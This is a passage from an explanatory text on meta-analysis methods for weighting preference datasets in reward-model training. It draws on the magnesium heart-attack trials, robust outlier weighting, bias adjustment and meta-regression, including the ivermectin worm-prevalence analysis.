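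These predictions assume that the effects are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the estimates, the analyst expects the effects to differ but has no reason to expect any particular one to be larger. This assumption is doubtful for many preference datasets. If one team told its annotators to reward caution and another did not, the analyst could guess which effect would be larger and should model that difference instead of treating it as random. The formula also assumes that the true effects are normally distributed, which five datasets can't confirm.

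### The magnesium trials

An instructive dispute about the two models concerns magnesium, which doctors once hoped would save lives after a heart attack. It limited heart damage in animals, and eight small trials with just over 1,000 patients in total suggested that an infusion roughly halved deaths. A larger British trial, LIMIT-2, then found a reduction of about a quarter among 2,316 patients, although its confidence interval ran from a halving to almost no difference.

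*ISIS-4* (ISIS-4 Collaborative Group, 1995), the next trial, was far larger, with 58,050 patients randomised at 1,086 hospitals. Within five weeks, deaths were more common among patients assigned to magnesium (7.64%) than among the others (7.24%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

In *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Shrier, Boivin and colleagues (2008) calculated the fixed-effect and random-effects averages as the evidence accumulated. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with magnesium. The last two columns come from an experiment in which they showed the evidence to eight reviewers.

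| Trials | Patients | Fixed-effect odds ratio | Random-effects odds ratio | I² | Reviewers who saw a proven benefit | Reviewers who would recommend it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 415 | 0.40 (0.19 to 0.83) | 0.40 (0.18 to 0.86) | 0% | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 5 | 597 | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.61) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.66) | 0% | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 10 | 3,685 | 0.64 (0.52 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.53 to 0.81) | 21% | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
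| 20 | 63,047 | 1.02 (0.96 to 1.08) | 0.65 (0.48 to 0.87) | 59% | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 23 | 69,505 | 1.01 (0.96 to 1.07) | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.92) | 59% | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The two models gave similar averages until ISIS-4 was added, between the tenth and the twentieth trials. The fixed-effect average then jumped to 1.02, which indicates no benefit. The random-effects average barely changed and still showed a significant reduction in deaths of about a third, even though more than nine tenths of the patients came from ISIS-4, which had found no reduction.

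This happened for the same reason that E gained weight in the caution example. The published figures imply that ISIS-4 had about 90% of the fixed-effect weight but probably less than a fifth of the random-effects weight. The small trials, which mostly favoured magnesium, had the rest. Because ISIS-4's result differed from theirs, it increased the measured heterogeneity, which then reduced its own weight.

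A prediction interval would have been a useful warning. The published figures imply a τ of roughly 0.35, which gives a range of about 0.3 to 1.5 for the odds ratio in a new trial. That range would have made it hard to claim that magnesium reliably saves lives, although the average alone seemed to show it.

#### Why the small trials differed

One explanation is bias in the small trials, particularly the kind of selective publication that made antidepressants look better than they were. *Misleading meta-analysis* examines the magnesium trials with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its size. Without such bias, the small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the result of the large ones. A wider search for missing small trials found five more, all favouring magnesium, two of them significantly. If there were unfavourable trials that would have balanced the plot,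 the search didn't find them.

The ISIS-4 investigators also argued that few treatments halve deaths from heart attacks, while many have small effects or none. A small trial can reach significance only by showing a huge effect, so a significant result from a small trial is more likely to be due to chance or selection than one with the same p-value from a large trial. They therefore thought it reasonable to distrust a difference of three standard errors among 1,000 patients but trust the same difference among 100,000.

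Defenders of magnesium blamed the timing of the treatment. *Long-term outcome after intravenous magnesium sulphate in suspected acute myocardial infarction* (1994) describes how doctors in LIMIT-2 gave the first injection before any clot-dissolving drug. In ISIS-4 it generally came after the first hour or so of that treatment. If magnesium protects the heart only when it is already in the blood when circulation returns, ISIS-4 may have tested it too late. On this view the trials had different true effects, and one large trial of late treatment shouldn't outweigh many small trials of early treatment.

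ISIS-4 was large enough to check much of this. Outcomes still tended to be worse with magnesium among the 23,000 patients who entered within six hours of their first symptoms, and among patients who received no clot-dissolving drug, for whom the order of treatment couldn't matter. Few patients in the earliest small trials would have received such a drug, so its timing can't easily explain why those trials had such favourable results.

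A later trial tested the timing explanation more directly. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's summary, *Magnesium in Coronaries (MAGIC)*, investigators gave early magnesium or a placebo to 6,213 high-risk patients under conditions meant to maximise any benefit. Magnesium had no effect on deaths within 30 days. *The role of magnesium in cardiac arrest* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 26 trials that found no advantage from either early or late treatment. The timing explanation was reasonable in 1995, but it now looks wrong, and bias in the small trials is the better explanation.

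After ten trials, the fixed-effect model was just as wrong as the random-effects model and had a slightly narrower interval, so this case does not show that it is the safer choice. Yoneoka and Rieck applied it to seven of the early trials and got an odds ratio of 2.22 in magnesium's favour (1.40 to 3.53). It later gave the right answer only because there was a very large, sound trial. If the timing explanation had been correct, the fixed-effect average would have hidden the benefit of giving magnesium early.

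Higgins and colleagues advise using random-effects averages with great caution, or not at all, when small and large studies differ systematically. The formula treats real differences and bias the same way. It adds the same variance, τ², to every study's own variance, as though each study were equally likely to lie above or below the mean. That assumption fails when the small studies all err in the same direction.

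#### Eight reviewers with the same evidence

The reviewers in the experiment by Shrier and colleagues had all published systematic reviews or meta-analyses. They received six packages of evidence in chronological order. Each contained new trial reports, the fixed-effect and random-effects averages, and several plots, including some for detecting publication bias. The experimenters told the reviewers to ignore anything they already knew about magnesium.

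After 20 trials, five of the eight reviewers thought the evidence had shown a benefit, and four would have recommended magnesium. One reviewer went from unsure to convinced after reading the package that contained ISIS-4, while another, who had supported the treatment after ten trials, turned against it. Among the sceptics, one had wanted another large study before recommending magnesium, and another had already found the effect too large to believe and suspected publication bias.

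The experiment involved only eight people from one city and one medical question, so it can't show how common such splits are. But these reviewers saw both averages and still disagreed, so reporting both isn't enough to guarantee agreement. They still had to judge whether the small trials were credible, which neither formula could determine.

### How often large trials contradict meta-analyses

Magnesium was an extreme case. In *Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials*, LeLorier and colleagues (1997) tried to measure how often such reversals happen. They collected trials of at least 1,000 patients that four leading medical journals had published from 1991 to 1994, and looked for earlier meta-analyses of the same treatments. They found 12 trials and 19 meta-analyses, with 40 outcomes to compare.

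They treated the large trial as the truth and the meta-analysis as a test for predicting it. The trial failed to confirm the benefit in 32% of cases where the meta-analysis had found a significant one, and showed a benefit in 33% of cases where the meta-analysis had found none. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35 (0.06 to 0.64).

These figures exaggerate the conflict because they depend on which side of the significance threshold each result fell. The two estimates pointed in the same direction for 32 of the 40 outcomes and were never significant in opposite directions. The difference between them was significant for five outcomes, whereas chance alone would produce about two.

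The choice of model explains little of this. Fixed-effect meta-analyses found five significant benefits that did not appear in the later trials. LeLorier and colleagues could recalculate four of them with random effects, and all four remained significant. The study also lists magnesium among the cases of very good agreement, but its search ended in 1994, a year before *ISIS-4* appeared.

Treating one large trial as the truth is questionable too. *Discrepancies among megatrials* (Furukawa, Streiner and Hori, 2000) compared 289 pairs of trials that addressed the same question and each had more than 1,000 participants. Only 73% of the pairs had statistically compatible results, with a kappa of 0.40. Among the large trials from LeLorier's article, kappa was 0.33. Large trials thus agreed with each other about as well as meta-analyses had agreed with them.

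*Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* gives some support to random effects. It found that small and large trials usually had compatible results, but that fixed-effect calculations produced twice as many disagreements as random-effects calculations. Some of those disagreements probably arose because the fixed-effect intervals were too narrow.

The best recent evidence suggests that the bias that probably misled doctors about magnesium is real but usually small. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024) compared 82 trials that each had more than 10,000 participants with smaller trials. For the main outcomes, the odds ratios in the two groups were the same on average (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.04). The exception was smaller trials published before the very large one, whose odds ratios were about 5% more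 favourable (1% to 10%).

### One huge dataset and many small ones

Mixtures of preference data often resemble the magnesium trials, with one large dataset and several much smaller ones. In the eight-dataset RLHFlow mixture, merging gives UltraFeedback 49 times the weight of Distilabel-Orca. If τ were 0.42, as in the example, random-effects weights would be almost equal, at about 12.5% each, because even the smallest dataset's sampling variance is tiny compared with τ². One pair from Distilabel-Orca would then count as much as 49 pairs from UltraFeedback.

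Either model can produce a badly biased average. Suppose one huge dataset has 90% of the fixed-effect weight and nine small ones share the rest, while the random-effects model weights all ten equally. If only the huge dataset is biased, by 0.5, the fixed-effect average is off by 0.45 and the random-effects average by 0.05. If only the nine small datasets have that bias, the two errors are reversed. The right model depends on which datasets are sound, so checking each source matters more than choosing the formula.

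ISIS-4 was large, but it deserved its influence because it assigned patients at random, measured an outcome that is hard to misjudge and captured about 99% of the deaths. Preference datasets are often large because their labels were cheap. UltraFeedback, for example, is large because GPT-4 can rate answers quickly. A few thousand careful expert judgements may be better evidence of what people want than a much larger set of such ratings.

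Small datasets aren't automatically better, though. Their builders may keep only the pairs on which all the annotators agreed, which exaggerates the measured preference. If small datasets tend to have stricter filters than large ones, they will show stronger preferences, just as small trials showed stronger benefits. Nobody seems to have checked whether preference data has this pattern. An analyst could look for it by plotting each dataset's effect against its standard error, but with five or ten datasets the plot would reveal only a strong pattern.

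Nearly equal weights also make the result depend on what counts as one dataset. The four datasets that GPT-4 labelled have 66% of the weight if all the data are merged, 50% if each dataset counts equally, and 20% if the analyst first combines those four into a single source. Splitting a dataset into ten parts and releasing them separately would greatly increase its influence. The analyst should therefore decide which datasets belong together before calculating weights.

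Random-effects weights are also specific to a single effect. If the same datasets disagree about caution but agree about factual accuracy, they will get nearly equal weights for caution, while the more precise datasets will get more weight for accuracy. Merging all the pairs allows only one weight per dataset, so a developer would have to choose which attribute matters most or compromise between attributes.

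No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model with random-effects weights, so we don't know whether they would improve one. But calculating both averages for a few important attributes takes little computation. If they differ substantially, the large and small datasets disagree systematically, and the developer should find out why before choosing the weights. A developer who trusts the largest dataset can keep the fixed-effect weights but not the fixed-effect interval. In the caution example, the fixed-effect average is 0.27, and the standard error of 0.28 calculated earlier gives an interval from −0.28 to 0.82.

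## Giving less weight to outlying datasets

Dataset E has 18% of the weight in the random-effects average for caution, although it is the only dataset in which the cautious answer loses. An analyst can reduce E's weight because its result is far from the others, or because someone who examined how its labels were made considers it less reliable or relevant. Nobody appears to have tested either approach on preference datasets for reward models, so the evidence comes from medicine and simulations.

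### Measuring each dataset's influence

The simplest check is to leave out one dataset at a time and recalculate the average and τ from the other four. Wolfgang Viechtbauer and Mike Cheung adapted this and related checks from ordinary regression in 2010. One of them is the deleted residual, the distance between a dataset's estimate and the average of the others, divided by the standard deviation that the model predicts for that distance:

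$$t_k = \frac{\hat\theta_k - \hat\mu_{(-k)}}{\sqrt{s_k^2+\hat\tau_{(-k)}^2+\text{SE}(\hat\mu_{(-k)})^2}}, \qquad t_E = \frac{-0.60-0.49}{\sqrt{0.040+0.143+0.039}} = -2.3$$

The subscript (−k) means that the calculation leaves out dataset k. Including dataset E pulls the average towards E and inflates τ, which makes E seem less unusual.

| Dataset left out | Average of the other four | τ of the other four | Deleted residual |
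|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.17 | 0.38 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.47 | −0.5 |
| E | 0.49 | 0.38 | −2.3 |

Leaving out dataset E raises the average from 0.30 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.69) to 0.49 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.88). Whether the data show a clear preference for caution therefore depends on that one dataset.

It is less clear whether E is an outlier. A common rule, used for example in *Cross-language phonological activation in bilingual visual word recognition*, flags residuals beyond 1.96 in either direction. With five datasets, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will be flagged by chance. *Strengthening women's empowerment and gender equality in fragile contexts* uses a limit that rises with the number of studies and would be 2.58 here. E's residual is beyond the first limit but not the second. With Paule and Mandel's estimate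 of τ, however, it is −2.9, which is beyond both.

An outlier does not always have much influence on the result. *Plot of Influence Diagnostics*, a page in the documentation of the widely used statistics package metafor, shows a meta-analysis with three outlying studies, only two of which affect the result much. Influence also depends on the model. Under the fixed-effect model, leaving out E moves the average only from 0.27 to 0.31, while leaving out D, which is not an outlier, moves it to 0.55.

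### Weights that fall with distance

Robust methods reduce the weight of distant estimates automatically. A well-known version goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in the 1960s. The analyst starts with the random-effects average and calculates how many standard deviations z each estimate lies from it. Each weight is then multiplied by

$$h(z) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1.345}{|z|}\right)$$

Dataset E has a z of −1.91, so its factor is 1.345/1.91 = 0.70, and it loses 30% of its weight. The other four datasets lie within 1.345 standard deviations and keep their full weight. The average rises from 0.30 to 0.35. Repeating the calculation with τ unchanged raises the average to 0.36, and further repeats don't change it.

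Huber's factor limits an outlier's influence but never removes it. Beyond 1.345 standard deviations, the weight is inversely proportional to the distance, so the outlier's influence, which is the product of the two, stays constant. Tukey's biweight instead reduces the weight to zero for estimates beyond a certain distance.

This protection is weak when there are few datasets. If the datasets are so large that sampling error is negligible, τ is the standard deviation of their effects, and none of K values can lie more than (K − 1)/√K standard deviations from their mean. For five datasets the limit is 1.79, so an outlier keeps at least 75% of its weight on the first step, even if its effect is −60, because it inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. It is better to use a measure of spread that one extreme value can't distort, such as one based on the median distance from the median.

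#### Heavy-tailed random effects

The usual random-effects model assumes that effects follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. A t-distribution has heavier tails, so an occasional extreme effect is less unexpected and shifts the average less. Rose Baker and Dan Jackson applied this idea to meta-analysis in 2008, as did Katherine Lee and Simon Thompson, who also tried skewed distributions.

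Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution for outlier accommodation*, use a t-distribution for the whole estimate, including its sampling error. This gives a simple formula for the factor that multiplies each weight:

$$u(z) = \frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}$$

The degrees of freedom, ν, set how heavy the tails are. With ν at 3, E's factor is 4/(3 + 3.66) = 0.60, while datasets near the average have factors slightly above 1. After one step, E's share of the total weight falls from 18% to 10% and the average rises to 0.36. The factor falls with the square of the distance, so a dataset that is extreme enough has almost no influence.

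Five datasets contain little information about the tails of a distribution, so the analyst's choice of ν largely determines the discount, even though ν is meant to be estimated from the data. E's factor would be 0.43 with ν at 1 and 0.92 with ν at 30. Wang and colleagues also show that the model can tolerate a share of extreme outliers no larger than 1/(ν + 1). With ν at 3 that limit is 25%, which allows one bad dataset in five but not two.

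#### Mixtures with an outlier class

In a mixture model, each dataset belongs either to an ordinary class or to an outlier class. In Ken Beath's version from 2014, both classes have the same mean, but effects in the outlier class vary much more:

$$\theta_k \sim (1-\pi)\,N(\mu,\tau_1^2) + \pi\,N(\mu,\tau_2^2)$$

Suppose μ is 0.45, τ₁ is 0.3, τ₂ is 1, and 10% of datasets are outliers. E's estimate then has a 62% probability of coming from the outlier class, and D's has a 6% probability. Averaging over the two possibilities cuts E's weight by just over half. If 30% of datasets were outliers, the probability for E would be 86%. Beath suggests calling a study an outlier at 90%, which E doesn't reach in either case. The main difficulty is estimating the size and spread of an outlier class that may contain only one dataset.

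#### How these methods perform

Wang and colleagues compared several models on published sets of trials. The table shows the average effect under each model. One set has ten trials of CDP-choline, a treatment for memory problems in older people, and one of those trials reported a far larger benefit than the others. For the last column, the team added an invented trial with an implausible effect of 60 and made the original outlier look more precise.

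| Model | Magnesium, 16 trials | Fluoride toothpaste, 70 trials | CDP-choline, 10 trials | CDP-choline with an invented trial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | −0.75 | −0.30 | 0.39 | 5.88 |
| t-distribution for true effects | −0.75 | −0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Mixture with outlier class | −0.75 | −0.28 | 0.19 | 5.88 |
| Skewed distribution | −0.75 | −0.27 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| t-distribution for whole estimate | −0.75 | −0.28 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

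The robust models estimate a benefit of CDP-choline about half as large as the normal model does. For toothpaste, their results are almost the same as the normal model's, because three outliers among 70 trials have little influence. The mixture model failed on the invented trial, which was the most obvious outlier. It fitted the data no better than the normal model, which suggests that its algorithm never found the outlier class. Beath's method is known to be sensitive to the algorithm's starting values.

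Robust models are not generally better, though. In *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random effects normality assumption*, Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024) compared 15 models in 22 simulated situations, with 1,000 meta-analyses of 14 or 26 studies in each. The models had similar errors in estimating the average effect, and the usual normal model did about as well as the more complex ones in most situations. When true effects varied widely, the t and mixture models tended to do worse. The simulations did not include isolated gross errors, where robust models should help most. The team also warns that some of these models may not be useful with very few studies, and there are usually very few preference datasets to combine.

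*A random effects variance shift model for detecting and accommodating outliers* (Gumedze and Jackson, 2011) describes a more cautious method. It adds extra variance to one study at a time and uses simulated data to test whether this improves the fit by more than chance would. If it does, the study stays in the analysis with the larger variance and therefore less weight. In the CDP-choline data, this lowered the average from 0.40 to 0.19 and the estimate of τ² from 0.19 to zero. Gumedze and Jackson prefer this to deleting the study because excluding trials for their findings introduces bias. They still recommend the result only as a check on the ordinary analysis, partly because conclusions are questionable when the model was chosen using a statistical test.

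### Judging quality instead of distance

An analyst can also decide how much to trust a dataset without looking at its effect. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) describes the most thorough method. For preference data, it would work roughly as follows.

The analyst first writes down the target question, for example how much the intended users value caution when they make borderline requests. Next comes a short description of an ideal version of each dataset, with the same annotators and instructions but no faults in the work. Differences between the real dataset and its ideal version, such as rushed labels, are internal biases. Differences between the ideal version and the target question, such as a different group of users, are external biases. Several assessors then give a range for each bias that they think is twice as likely to contain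 the true value as not. The middle of the range becomes the expected bias b, and half its width becomes a standard deviation σ:

$$\hat\theta_k^{\,adj} = \hat\theta_k - \sum_j b_{kj}, \qquad s_k^{2\,adj} = s_k^2 + \sum_j \sigma_{kj}^2$$

Suppose E's instructions told annotators to penalise unnecessary warnings, and the assessors think this changed the effect by between −0.7 and −0.1. The expected bias is −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting this bias moves E's estimate from −0.6 to −0.2, and including its uncertainty raises the standard error from 0.20 to 0.36. The random-effects average becomes 0.41, and E's share of the weight falls from 18% to 13%. Noisy labelling shrinks an effect instead of shifting it, so it needs a different adjustment. Turner and colleagues treat such biases as multipliers.

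They tried the method on eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was randomised. Four assessors, the paper's own authors, judged the biases. Adjusting for these biases changed the odds ratio from 0.28 (0.17 to 0.46) to 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) and almost tripled the variance of the combined estimate. The estimate of τ² fell from 0.05 to zero, but this is weak evidence that the assessors had identified the right biases. The adjusted estimates were closer together, but each was also much less certain, which makes any remaining disagreement harder to detect.

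The procedure would take four assessors at least 55 hours for five datasets, based on Turner and colleagues' figures. That is a lot of time for one coefficient, but much of the work could be reused for other attributes.

#### Quality weights and power priors

Simpler methods replace these judgements with a single number per study. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a scheme by David Spiegelhalter and Nicky Best that gives randomised trials a quality weight q of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. The analyst divides τ² by q for each study, so a q of 0.5 means that internal bias adds as much variance as the ordinary differences between studies, and a q of 0.2 means that it adds four times as much. Giving E a q of 0.5 would raise the average from 0.30 to 0.38, and a q of 0.2 would raise it to 0.44. Doi and Thalib's quality-effects model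 (2008) also starts from quality scores, but it redistributes weight from low-scoring studies to the others.

A power prior discounts a source by raising its likelihood, the probability of its data given the effect, to a power a between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta \mid X, X^*) \propto L(\theta \mid X)\, L(\theta \mid X^*)^a\, p(\theta)$$

Here X is the trusted data, X* is the discounted source and p(θ) is the analyst's prior belief about θ. This would be easy to use in training a reward model, because raising a likelihood to the power a multiplies its Bradley-Terry loss by a. With a at 0.1, UltraFeedback's 340,025 pairs would count as about 34,000.

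The same discount does little in a random-effects average. If D's pairs counted for a tenth as much, its share of the fixed-effect weight would fall from 62% to 14%, but its share of the random-effects weight would only fall from 22% to 20%. Sampling error is such a small part of D's variance in the random-effects average that increasing it tenfold barely changes the total. An analyst who doubts a large dataset should therefore add variance for possible bias, as a quality weight does, instead of discounting its pairs.

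The developer still has to choose *a*. Villner and Bottai mention an analysis that based it on publication year, study population and design. If the developer has trusted labels from the intended users, those can help determine the weights.

#### Objections to quality scores

Sander Greenland and Keith O'Rourke criticised quality scores in 2001, and Turner and colleagues regard weighting by such scores as inadequate. Many items in a typical score may have nothing to do with bias. A preference dataset could lose points for poor documentation even if its labels are excellent. A score also doesn't reflect the direction of a bias. If one dataset overstates the value of caution by 0.4 and another understates it by 0.4, both may lose the same amount of weight. If every dataset has the same bias, changing the weights can't remove it.

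Bias adjustment avoids these problems by estimating the size and direction of each bias, but it depends even more on judgement. Villner and Bottai point out that experts can be wrong, and that the adjusted result then repeats their mistakes. Turner and colleagues argue that ordinary meta-analysis involves stronger judgements, because it excludes some studies entirely and treats the rest as perfect. Their method at least makes the judgements visible, so others can change them and see how the result changes.

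That reply is convincing for biases that people can assess from a description of the study. But for preference data, there is little evidence on how much a particular instruction or pay scheme changes the log-odds. An analyst can avoid false precision by reporting results for a range of discounts. In the caution example, with τ held at 0.42, every possible quality weight for E gives an average between 0.30 and 0.50.

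### When the outlier is right

Robust methods assume that most datasets are sound and that one far from the rest is more likely to be wrong. This is often reasonable. In *Effectiveness of osteopathic craniosacral techniques*, reviewers had rated all three outlying trials at high risk of bias, and removing them reduced I² from 91% to 15%. The discredited DECREASE trials were also far from the other trials. But distance alone can't distinguish these cases from two others.

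#### Most datasets share a bias

Suppose an effect measures how much annotators prefer padded answers, and the intended users don't care about padding, so the correct value is zero. Four datasets from hurried annotators, who reward length, give effects of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. A fifth, from careful annotators, gives zero. All the standard errors are 0.1. The random-effects average is 0.64, already far too high. One step of Huber's method raises it to 0.67, and leaving out the careful dataset raises it to 0.80. That dataset has a deleted residual of −7.2, so any standard test would flag it as an outlier.

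Shared biases are plausible in the eight-dataset RLHFlow mixture, because GPT-4 labelled half of the datasets. If GPT-4 favours long answers, those four datasets will tend to agree, and a robust method may treat human annotators who disagree as outliers. Combining the four into one source first would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't help against a bias that GPT-4 shares with many human annotators.

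The 16 magnesium trials in the table above, which include ISIS-4, gave a similar result. None of the robust models found an outlier, and all gave the same average as the normal model, equivalent to halving the odds of death. Gumedze and Jackson found only very weak evidence of any outlier, and the closest to being one was ISIS-4. Discounting it would have reduced the influence of the most reliable trial.

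#### The outlier records a minority's preferences

E's annotators may also have labelled carefully and dislike caution. They might be pharmacists who ask about dangerous doses every day and find repeated warnings a nuisance. Their labels would then contain no error for a robust method to correct. If the five groups of annotators represent equal numbers of users, the average preference among all users, including the pharmacists, is 0.28. Leaving out E changes this to 0.50, the average for the other four groups.

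Reducing E's weight therefore gives the pharmacists less say because they disagree with other people. In medicine, it is usually sensible to discount a trial that may have measured a drug's effect badly. With preferences, the same calculation can amount to a decision about whose wishes count, and a developer should make that decision openly. Keeping E in the average doesn't solve the problem either, because the average still favours caution.

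Other information can help distinguish a minority view from labelling errors. Careless labelling would weaken E's preferences on most attributes, not only on caution. E's annotators are more likely to really differ about caution if they repeat their choices reliably and prefer correct answers as strongly as other annotators do. Asking them to label some pairs from another dataset would be a stronger test.

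### What to do with an outlier

An analyst should first look for mistakes that can be corrected. Someone may have swapped the winning and losing responses when converting E's files. Reversing the labels would then change E's effect to +0.6, the same as B's. A swap would also have reversed every other preference in the dataset, so E's annotators would seem to prefer wrong answers to right ones. When a source contradicts itself, the analyst can run the analysis with each version. The 2026 review *Diagnostic Yield and Incremental Value of 16S rRNA Gene PCR and Sequencing* did this for a study that reported 43 positive cases out of 79 in its results but 40 in its abstract.

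If there is no mistake, the dataset may differ from the others in a way that explains its result. *The effects of ageing on fatigue and endurance* found one study in which older adults had better back-muscle endurance than younger ones, contrary to all the others. That study was the only one to test people while they were moving. The reviewers excluded it from the main analysis, which is defensible if the question is about holding a fixed position. But almost every dataset is unique in some way, so an explanation found after seeing the result needs further evidence. If the difference is recorded in the data, the analyst can test it as a moderator.

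Discounting a dataset makes sense when the reason to distrust it doesn't depend on its effect. The analyst should apply the same standard to the other datasets and, ideally, choose the size of the discount before seeing how it changes the average. For example, very fast labelling could justify a quality weight of 0.5. A residual of −2.3 is a good reason to check how fast the annotators worked, but it doesn't justify a discount by itself.

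If none of this settles the matter, the analyst should keep the dataset in the main analysis and report the result with and without it. For caution, the average is 0.30 (−0.09 to 0.69) with E and 0.49 (0.11 to 0.88) without it. A developer who would train the same reward model in either case can stop there. If the choice would change how the chatbot answers borderline requests, a few hundred labels from its intended users would be more useful than another way of weighting E.

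## Finding out why the datasets disagree

Suppose that health professionals labelled datasets D and E, and members of the public labelled A, B and C. Professionals who see the same warnings every day may value caution less, which would explain why D and E have the lowest effects. An analyst can test this explanation by using a recorded feature of the datasets, here annotator type, as a moderator. If the explanation holds up, annotator type predicts part of the disagreement that τ otherwise measures as random variation.

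### Subgroup analysis and meta-regression

In a subgroup analysis, the analyst divides the datasets by the moderator, averages each group and tests whether the averages differ. Meta-regression does the same with an equation, which also works for moderators measured on a scale, such as an average difference in length:

$$\hat\theta_k = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_k + u_k + e_k, \qquad u_k \sim N(0,\tau_{res}^2), \quad e_k \sim N(0,s_k^2)$$

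In the example, x is 1 for datasets labelled by professionals and 0 for the others. β₀ is the average effect among the public, and β₁ is the difference between professionals and the public. The term u is the heterogeneity that the moderator doesn't explain, and e is sampling error.

Q was 70.8 for all five datasets together. Calculated within the two groups and added up, it is only 14.4, with 3 degrees of freedom. DerSimonian and Laird's formula, applied in the same way, gives

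$$\hat\tau_{res}^2 = \frac{14.42-3}{180.39} = 0.063$$

Accounting for annotator type reduces the between-dataset variance τ² from 0.180 to 0.063, a drop of about 65%. The average effect is 0.65 among the public, where the cautious answer wins 66% of the time, and −0.17 among professionals, where it wins 46% of the time. Annotator type doesn't explain all the disagreement, because D and E still differ by far more than chance allows.

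The explanation is also less convincing than the 65% figure suggests. With the Hartung-Knapp correction, the difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.06. Five datasets can be divided into two groups in only 15 ways, and this division lowers τ² the most. A feature assigned by coin toss would produce the same division one time in 16. An analyst who tried 20 such features would have a 72% chance of finding at least one that "explained" 65% of the variance.

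In their medical guidance, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and recommend at least ten for each moderator. They also tell reviewers to choose a few moderators in advance, each for a scientific reason. Few mixtures of preference data contain ten independent datasets. Nobody appears to have published a meta-regression of preference datasets for training a reward model, so its value there is untested.

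### The worm behind the ivermectin results

Even after reviewers removed the fraudulent ivermectin trials, some of the remaining ones showed more benefit than others. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* tested whether worm infections could explain the difference. Ivermectin kills *Strongyloides*, an intestinal worm common in parts of Latin America, Africa and Asia. Doctors often give COVID-19 patients corticosteroids, which weaken the immune system and can let the worm spread through the body, which is fatal in up to 90% of cases. Only the treatment group in an ivermectin trial receives the drug that prevents this, so ivermectin could save lives there without doing anything against COVID-19.

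The analysis covered 12 trials with 3,901 patients and split them by whether the worm's local prevalence was above or below 8.1%, its estimated worldwide average. The risk ratio for death was 0.84 (0.60 to 1.18) in the eight low-prevalence trials and 0.25 (0.09 to 0.70) in the four high-prevalence trials. Only the second result is significant, but that alone is not evidence of a difference, because one group may contain more information than the other. Deeks and colleagues insist on comparing the groups directly. The ratio of the two risk ratios is 0.30, with an interval from about 0.10 to 0.88, and the test for a difference gave P = 0.03. A meta-regression on prevalence found that the risk ratio fell by 39% for every five-percentage-point increase in prevalence (1% to 62%, P = 0.046).

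The estimate of τ² was nevertheless zero. The published figures imply a total Q of about 9, while chance alone would produce about 11 with 12 trials, so there was no excess variation. But the trend with prevalence accounts for about 4 of those 9 units, where chance would produce about 1. An analyst who stopped at the zero estimate would have missed this trend, because Q measures disagreement of any kind and is therefore insensitive to one particular pattern. The interval for τ² also ran up to 0.94, so it did not rule out large differences.

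The evidence for this moderator is still weak. The whole result for high-prevalence regions comes from four trials with few deaths. The 8.1% cut-off has no special biological meaning, although any cut-off between 7.0% and 10.4% gives the same groups because no trial had a prevalence in that range. A cut-off of 12% would have moved the Indian trial into the low-prevalence group. The results held qualitatively under the Hartung-Knapp correction and in a test that reshuffled the data 10,000 times.

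A more serious problem is that the prevalence figures describe countries or regions, not patients. Almost none of the trials mentioned testing patients for worms, so we don't know whether those who died were infected. Places where the worm is common also differ in wealth and hospital care. In the Colombian trial, whose prevalence figure was the highest at 18.4%, only 3% to 6% of patients received corticosteroids. The team argues that COVID-19 can make the infection more dangerous even without corticosteroids, which is possible but makes the explanation harder to test.

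### Moderators worth recording for preference data

The people running the ivermectin trials had mostly not measured the important moderator. Preference datasets have the same problem when their builders don't release the instructions or describe the annotators. The table lists seven features that could plausibly change a measured preference, and where an analyst can study each one within a single dataset.

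| Moderator | Why the effect might change | Where it varies within a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Specialists may find warnings redundant | MultiPref, where experts and non-experts labelled the same pairs |
| Country | Ideas of politeness and risk differ | PRISM (38 countries) and Community Alignment (5) |
| Instructions | Annotators may judge helpfulness or harmlessness | HH-RLHF, though its two parts also have different prompts |
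| Domain | A long answer suits some questions better than others | Arena, after sorting conversations by topic |
| Response models | Annotators may reward a strong model and, with it, that model's style | PRISM, which used 21 models |
| Length difference | The more cautious answer is often longer | Almost every dataset |
| Human or AI labels | AI labellers may apply simpler rules | MultiPref, and the Arena votes that Gemini relabelled |

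Datasets that differ in one of these features tend to differ in others too. Findeis and colleagues found that Arena's voters and PRISM's annotators both reward confident and factually correct answers, but that PRISM's annotators prefer more polite and less casual language. This could be because PRISM concentrates on controversial topics, but it also recruited its annotators differently and used a different set of models. Two datasets aren't enough to separate these explanations statistically.

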